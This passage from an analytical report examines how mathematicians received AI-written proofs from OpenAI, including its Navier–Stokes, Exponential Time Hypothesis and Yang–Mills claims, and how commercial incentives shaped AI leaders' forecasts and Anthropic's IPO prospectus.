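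Lean would almost certainly have caught the sign error, since the next step would no longer have followed. This is why Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI published everything together, which left readers to separate the computer-checked results from the unchecked ones.

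The number of papers made checking harder. Even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelmed Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut. At one week per manuscript, a specialist working every week of the year would need about 14 years to check all 722. Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts on number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified.

Some of the manuscripts were also very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)). Lee also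 asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the papers, and it dismissed at least one of the most prominent results as a serious hallucination. This is poor evidence against the result, because a weaker model may fail to follow a stronger one's work, but it does show that asking another AI to check a proof is no substitute for a Lean proof.

Some opinions were positive. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release marked the start of a new era and mattered more than the Navier–Stokes proof.

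The results also don't show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published solutions to about 9 percent of them. The comparable figure for Google's Aletheia was about 2 percent, but on a different set of problems. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to list the problems its model had failed to solve, as open science requires. Without that list, readers can't tell which areas of mathematics or kinds of problem the model does badly on.

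Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. This would matter because Jacob Hilton's forecast for mathematics depended on automatic problem generation. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about where the questions came from.

### Three more results

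On 26 October, OpenAI announced solutions to three more long-standing problems. Press reports describe the first differently. Hindustan Times called it the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. TRT Haber, a Turkish broadcaster that reported on the company's statement, said OpenAI had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves even out over time, in all dimensions. Both reports can be right, because mathematicians already knew that the local smoothing conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture. OpenAI probably made the broader claim.

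The second result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions that each involve three switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, about a million for 20 switches and about 10³⁰ for 100. Cleverer methods bring the 2 down to roughly 1.3. According to the hypothesis, no method can bring it below some fixed number above 1.

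If OpenAI is right, there is no such barrier, and better methods can bring the number as close to 1 as anyone likes. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other tasks can't be done much faster, and those arguments would then rest on a false assumption. The puzzle may still be hard in practice, since a method that is faster for enormous n may be useless for n = 100. OpenAI released its model's output for both this result and the first, and said it had used Lean to confirm them.

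### Yang–Mills and the wording of a prize

The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but nobody had shown that the theory in its full form makes mathematical sense. The Millennium problem asks for a proof that the theory exists and a proof that it has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the existence proof.

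OpenAI's model had written a proof by 9 September, and the company finished the Lean version on 16 October. The announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), by the Columbia University mathematician Peter Woit, gave these dates but no details. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists under David Gross, who withheld it because they wanted to be convinced it was correct. OpenAI's own advisory group of mathematicians called for its immediate release.

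The committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November and published the Lean version, about a million lines of code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the committee's members, five physicists, had checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem, which Lean can't check. This let them vouch for the theorem, although they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

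Woit disagreed about that part. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quoted the official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless other techniques establish further properties of the limit, such as the mass gap. Woit argued that OpenAI had proved exactly this kind of existence.

The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on illustrates what he meant. It never settles down, but picking out every second number gives 1, 1, 1 and so on, which settles at 1. Because the numbers stay within a fixed range, some selection of them always approaches a limit. This is a compactness argument, and it does not identify the right limit or establish what properties the limit has. For Yang–Mills theory, the items in the sequence are approximations to the theory, and the limit is supposed to be the theory itself.

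Woit disputed whether the theorem is the one the prize asks for, which no proof checker can decide. He did not dispute that it follows from the axioms. Jaffe sits on the committee and co-wrote the exclusion, so the committee is unlikely to have overlooked it. Still, the sentence Woit quoted is explicit, and he had good reason to ask which further properties OpenAI had established. Witten called the proof "a very important milestone" but thought the mass gap was probably far off. He said the proof built on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and that he knew of no similar starting point for the mass gap.

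About a month after the announcement, the committee released the full manuscript, citing the controversy over its decision. According to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the manuscript also covers quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and a theory that OpenAI had described as a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. The committee's assessments of these parts were far from complete. Woit considered OpenAI's description plainly false because the theory lacks the Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model.

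### Checked but not digested

Anyone could check the Jacobian counterexample with fractions, but it still needed an explanation, which Terence Tao called a "digestion". The autumn proofs are far longer and also need explaining.

James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof, and that understanding had been the purpose of the problem. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, but thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. The practical benefits also depend on understanding the proof. Buckmaster hoped that insight into Navier–Stokes would lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift, and knowing only that a flow can break down doesn't provide those.

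A defender of the forecasts can reply that they promised only that the answers would be correct. Hilton's definition of superhuman mathematics required only formal proofs, and Christian Szegedy expected people to rely on such proofs without reading them. By these standards, the Navier–Stokes result is a clear success. About 105 hours after starting, OpenAI had a proof that Lean had accepted, and no mathematician had needed to referee it. Formal verification also helps people decide which proofs are worth trying to understand. Woit, one of OpenAI's harshest critics, wrote that a Lean-verified proof of something new and important means that the paper contains something worthwhile, however badly written it is. He saw no such assurance in AI-written claims about physics.

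The reply works for the forecasts about proofs, but not for claims that AI will replace mathematicians, whose work includes explaining results and choosing questions. OpenAI also aimed for more than correctness when it said the 722 manuscripts would "push the frontier of human knowledge". At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, Buzzard said the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

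No program can check whether an explanation has helped a mathematician to understand something. The leaders' argument therefore implies that AI should learn to explain proofs later than it learns to write them. Woit noted that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were already using AI agents to turn it into readable documents. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a translation from Lean back into English needs checking too, and a person would have to do it.

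## What the companies had to gain from these claims

In March 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. Anthropic had released its own coding product, Claude Code, as a research preview the month before, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. The forecast therefore also promoted that product, whether or not Amodei meant it to. This interest is a reason to look at which measure the company chose, and at what it said when a false statement could have cost it money, though it doesn't make the forecast false.

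### Anthropic's revenue and coding's share of it

Anthropic's run rate, which scales current revenue up to a full year, rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). The July figure is equivalent to about $375 million a month. Anthropic's booked revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion for the second. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, more than in the first half of the year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

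| When | Claim about coding | Anthropic's revenue | Source for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Programming will be among the areas that change fastest | $386 million in all of 2024 | Financial Express |
| March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | $1.4 billion a year (run rate) | Big Technology |
| February 2026 | AI will manage end-to-end coding in one or two years | $4.7 billion in the quarter | Understanding AI |
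| October 2026 | Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September | $16.96 billion in the quarter to September | The Tech Portal |

The share of this revenue that came from coding is less clear. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* says only that "much" of it comes from customers who use the models for coding. According to the investment site Inter Capital, Claude Code's annual revenue run rate passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. The latter figure was roughly 13 percent of the total, since Anthropic was earning about $19 billion a year at its first-quarter pace. Coding's full share must be higher, because other companies build their own coding tools on Anthropic's models. Amodei told Big Technology in 2025 that most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that bought access to the models in this way, though not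 all of those businesses used the models for code.

Spending per person also suggests that coding matters a great deal. According to Rijo, employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each user of Anthropic's business plan who doesn't write code. The software company that set out to double its output spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026, more than 11 times as much, although it was an unusually keen customer.

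One widely repeated market-share figure comes from an investor in Anthropic. The investment analysts at PitchBook (2026) credit Claude Code with 54 percent of enterprise coding. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* traces a 54 percent share of the coding market to a November 2025 survey of 495 American business decision-makers by that investor, Menlo Ventures. Inter Capital gives a range of 42 to 54 percent and calls the survey data independent. The top of that range matches Menlo's figure, so at least part of the data is probably not independent.

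Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. By the end of September it had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months (The Tech Portal). At the third quarter's pace, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year. Understanding AI argues that Anthropic needs to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup its commitments, and that demand for Claude Code may be nearing saturation. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the third quarter's slower growth on a weak run of models and expects growth to pick up. Whether or not it does, by autumn 2026 Anthropic needed investors to believe that automation would spread from coding to other work.

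### What the prospectus says

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Statements in the prospectus carried much more legal risk than Amodei's remarks to a podcaster. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement in the prospectus without having to prove that it lied on purpose. American law shields many companies' forecasts from such lawsuits, but not forecasts made in a first public offering.

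Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Each of its seven founders, including Amodei, planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, worth $250 million at an assumed price of $74, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Those shares would be worth about $280 million at the final price of $83. The founders have made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80 percent of their shares.

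According to the prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company doesn't say whether a contribution is a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or how much of the code goes into use without human corrections. Anthropic also acknowledges that outsiders have not verified several of its operating figures.

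Even so, the prospectus helps to date the claim. In May 2026, Anthropic counted over 80 percent of its merged code as AI-written. If the count in the prospectus is roughly comparable, Anthropic as a whole passed 90 percent between May and September. That would be at least seven months after Amodei called his forecast "absolutely true" within the company and at least eight months after his deadline.

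In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei estimated a productivity speed-up of 15 to 20 percent. The company reported a much larger figure in its prospectus, where its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures may be accurate, since the models improved in between and an engineer's job includes much besides writing code. But a reader of the prospectus who took 45 as a measure of productivity would be badly misled, and Amodei's estimate would have helped prevent that mistake. Legal liability discourages companies from reporting false numbers but does little to stop them from choosing impressive ones.

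The prospectus also reports that Anthropic's two largest customers, which it does not name, each brought in 12 percent of the company's revenue in 2025 (ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026)). Many large clients had no long-term contract (Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026)). Revenue in 2025 was therefore a poor guide to how widely companies had adopted AI, because two buyers could change it so much. By September 2026 no customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue, although the five largest still made up about a quarter. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year had risen from over 950 to over 11,900 in 12 months (Financial Express). This increase is better evidence of wide adoption than total revenue, though it covers every use of Claude, not just coding.

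Anthropic was much more guarded about the future in its prospectus than Amodei had been in interviews. It warned that its growth rate "may not be sustainable" (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026) and that there is "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed" (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). It also left the run-rate figure blank in the October version, but this may mean nothing, since companies often fill in such blanks in later versions.

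Anthropic expressed its optimism through the size of the market. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company in effect suggested a market of $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of all knowledge work done worldwide in 2025. The figure comes with no predicted date and no claim that AI can do the work, so nobody can show it to be wrong as a forecast. It still encourages investors to imagine Anthropic being paid for far more than code.

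The prospectus also changes the meaning of "close the loop", Amodei's old phrase for a model that tests its own code, to each version of Claude helping to build the next by running experiments, preparing training data, and writing and reviewing code. thezvi reads this as the core of the business plan. A test suite can check some of that work, but not whether an experiment is worth running.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

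OpenAI depended less on coding than Anthropic did. In 2025 it relied mainly on applications such as ChatGPT, while Anthropic mostly sold access to its models (Big Technology). But OpenAI released Codex, its own coding agent, about two months after Sam Altman and Kevin Weil talked about coding in March 2025. Altman had said that nobody was yet doing agentic coding "for real", a gap his company was preparing to fill, and Weil was responsible for OpenAI's products as chief product officer. Altman has since called going public this year "ill-advised", and OpenAI plans to wait until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI hasn't filed a prospectus, so its leaders' interviews can't yet be compared with one.

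Google gains from AI coding by selling its own models and by owning a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the IPO offer price (The Tech Portal). Anthropic has also committed to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud computing, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, therefore works for a company that profits when a competitor's coding agent sells well.

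Meta had the least to sell. It earns its money from advertising, and the coding assistant its finance chief described on a January 2025 call with investors was for its own engineers. But Mark Zuckerberg's forecast of an AI engineer on the same call gave investors a reason to accept heavy spending on AI.

Sceptics can also have a financial interest in their predictions. Arvind Krishna, who guessed that AI could write only 20 to 30 percent of code, runs IBM, which sells the time of consultants and programmers.

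### How an incentive can shape a claim

A company can mislead without making a false statement by choosing a flattering measure. Anthropic disclosed that the monthly value of its own use of Claude first exceeded its personnel expenses in April 2026 (Business Standard, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, 2026). It valued that use at the prices it charges customers and left out the shares it gives employees as part of their pay. A hypothetical company might pay its staff $100 million in cash and $100 million in shares, and use AI that would cost a customer $110 million but costs $40 million to run. It could truthfully report either that the value of its AI use exceeds its personnel expenses or that AI costs it a fifth as much as its staff. The 45-fold rise in code is also a flattering measure, since Demirer and colleagues found that AI raises the number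 of releases far less than the number of lines.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research accused Amodei of leaving a favourable misreading uncorrected. Most listeners would have taken Amodei's "absolutely true" to mean the whole company, and he limited it to many teams only when Marc Benioff asked. Yet he readily objected when people misread him as predicting 90 percent fewer software engineers, which made him look wrong. In his defence, he answered Benioff accurately as soon as he was asked, and people speak loosely in live interviews. In June 2026 Anthropic also published a figure lower than his, but by then the looser claim had been circulating for eight months.

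Companies can also use revenue as proof of capability. Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that its quarterly revenue had grown 86-fold since the end of 2024 while its headcount had grown a little over fivefold, and it attributed this partly to its employees' use of Claude (Business Standard). The growth is some evidence that the models are useful, since customers would hardly pay so much for models that didn't work. It is weak evidence of how much Claude helps the staff, because a company that charges by use can sell far more without hiring in proportion. Revenue also depends on prices, computing capacity and competition, so the fall in quarterly growth from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third (Yeni Şafak) doesn't show that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking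 its terms of service, probably including competitors that train their own models on Claude's answers (Mint).

Finally, a company can present its success in selling coding tools as a model for other kinds of work. Reuters reported on an Anthropic slide with the message that coding had changed and finance was next. Anthropic makes a similar comparison in its prospectus, saying that businesses adopted Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage (Rijo).

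This sales pitch fits badly with the argument from checkability. If AI learned to code early because a computer can run tests, finance should be harder, since no test can show today whether a ten-year investment was wise. Some financial work is easy to check, such as whether two sets of accounts agree, and AI may well take that over soon. But a company that wants to sell to every office has a reason to play down how unusually easy code is to check. Amodei's claim that training on checkable tasks also improves models at other work would remove the difficulty. He believed it strongly, but Anthropic also needed it to be true. Users who don't write code spent little, which suggests that sales for other office work had not yet matched sales for coding.

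### Did coding come first because it paid?

Coding may have improved first because AI companies expected it to be profitable and put their best people and most of their computing power into it, rather than because its answers can be checked. Daily Sabah credits Anthropic's early focus on training for coding with bringing the company to the front of the AI race and attracting business customers. Even Sholto Douglas, who argued for the checkability explanation, gave the value of coding as one of his reasons.

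Coding models had already improved sharply by the end of 2024, and Anthropic's revenue that year was less than a tenth of what it was a year later. Large sales therefore didn't cause the early progress, but the expectation of them could have, since investors fund AI companies years before any profit.

It is more useful to look at work where the two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Kind of work | If checkability decides | If money decides | What has happened |
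|---|---|---|---|
| Code: checkable and very valuable | Early | Early | Early |
| Mathematics: checkable, earns little directly | Early | Late | Early |
| Spreadsheets and similar office tasks: often checkable, less valuable than code | Early | Later | Later |
| Running a business: valuable, hard to check | Late | Early | Not yet |

Coding fits both explanations, so it doesn't help to choose between them. Mathematics and running a business fit the checkability explanation better, while office tasks fit the money explanation better. The simplest reading is that companies could train effectively only on checkable work, and chose among the checkable kinds by what they expected to gain. Four examples are very few, though, and running a business may be hard for AI for other reasons, such as its reliance on months of experience that nobody writes down.

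Mathematics is the strongest evidence against the money explanation, though it is imperfect. Businesses pay little for theorems, and NPR estimated that the run that produced the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost a customer at least six times the $1 million prize. But a famous theorem brings publicity that advertising can't easily buy, and it may help a company recruit researchers. Anthropic now also sells a product called Claude Science (Financial Express), so mathematical discoveries may lead to sales. Training models on mathematics also costs little. A company that cared only about money might therefore still have trained its models on mathematics early.

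OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model succeeded without formal verification tools, so checking by computer did not produce every mathematical success. This weakens the case that checkability explains the progress, unless earlier training on checkable problems had prepared the model.

### Mathematicians on the companies' motives

Several mathematicians thought the companies were competing for attention more than trying to advance mathematics. After OpenAI announced a proof that others could not yet read, Peter Woit titled a post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI asked him to drop his collaborator from Anthropic. If it did, that is the clearest sign of a commercial motive, since there is no mathematical reason to exclude an author because of where he works.

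Andrew Sutherland asked for a list of the problems that OpenAI's model had failed to solve. A company that sells AI has little to gain from publishing such a list, but without it mathematicians see only the results the company selected. Kevin Buzzard's objection that the companies do only one part of the job is also partly about incentives, because solving a problem makes headlines and the slow work of explaining the solution rarely does.

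Anthropic's results also came at a convenient time. It filed confidentially for its share offering in June 2026, then announced the Jacobian counterexample in July and its result on the Riemann zeta function in August, before it published the prospectus. This timing is weak evidence of a motive, because AI companies released mathematical results throughout the year.

What the companies had to gain doesn't affect whether the theorems are true, because Lean accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones whatever a company's motives. But checking a proof in Lean doesn't reveal which results a company left out, or how much people helped.

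### Reasons to give the claims some credit

Hassabis gave the same reason as Amodei for expecting code and mathematics to come first, although he expects human-level AI later, which suggests that the argument from checkability is not just a way to promote short timelines. He is not neutral, though, because his employer, Google, has a large stake in Anthropic. Better support comes from Andrej Karpathy and Sanjeev Arora, who had less to gain. Karpathy was running an education company when he made the argument, and Arora, who made it for mathematics, is a professor at Princeton.

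Some of the claims could also have hurt the companies. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and he opposed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation (Big Technology). Such statements worry voters and invite regulation. Critics reply that Anthropic practises "doom marketing" by describing its products as so good that they are dangerous. Days after its confidential filing, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, and Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported the criticism that June. Anthropic would not have had to slow down alone, since the suggestion applied only if competitors around the world agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement.

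The charge that these claims were advertising is hard to check, because it can be made against reassuring and alarming statements alike. Anthropic's prospectus offers a rough test, since a company that believed alarm sold shares would put plenty of it there. It has 93 pages of risk factors, but lawyers have their own reason to list every danger, because a company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed. After a close reading, thezvi thought that Anthropic played down the danger quite a lot and tried to sound like a normal company. If so, Anthropic expected alarm to put investors off, and Amodei's public warnings probably did the company some harm, though it may have been small. The head of Nvidia publicly rebuked him in 2025 for calling for limits on chip exports to China, but Nvidia was still among the companies that bought Anthropic shares in November 2026, in a $26 billion private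 sale alongside the public one (The Tech Portal).

Amodei also deserves credit for giving dates. Altman gave none in March 2025. Zuckerberg told investors only that an AI engineer would become "possible to build" in 2025, which is very hard to disprove. Amodei gave a number and a deadline, so Greenblatt could work out that he had missed it. A forecaster who only wanted attention could have got it with a vaguer claim, without risking a public failure. But the attention came at once, while the failure became clear six months later, when far fewer people were looking. The failure did not visibly hurt sales either. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its revenue in all of 2025, the year of the missed deadline.
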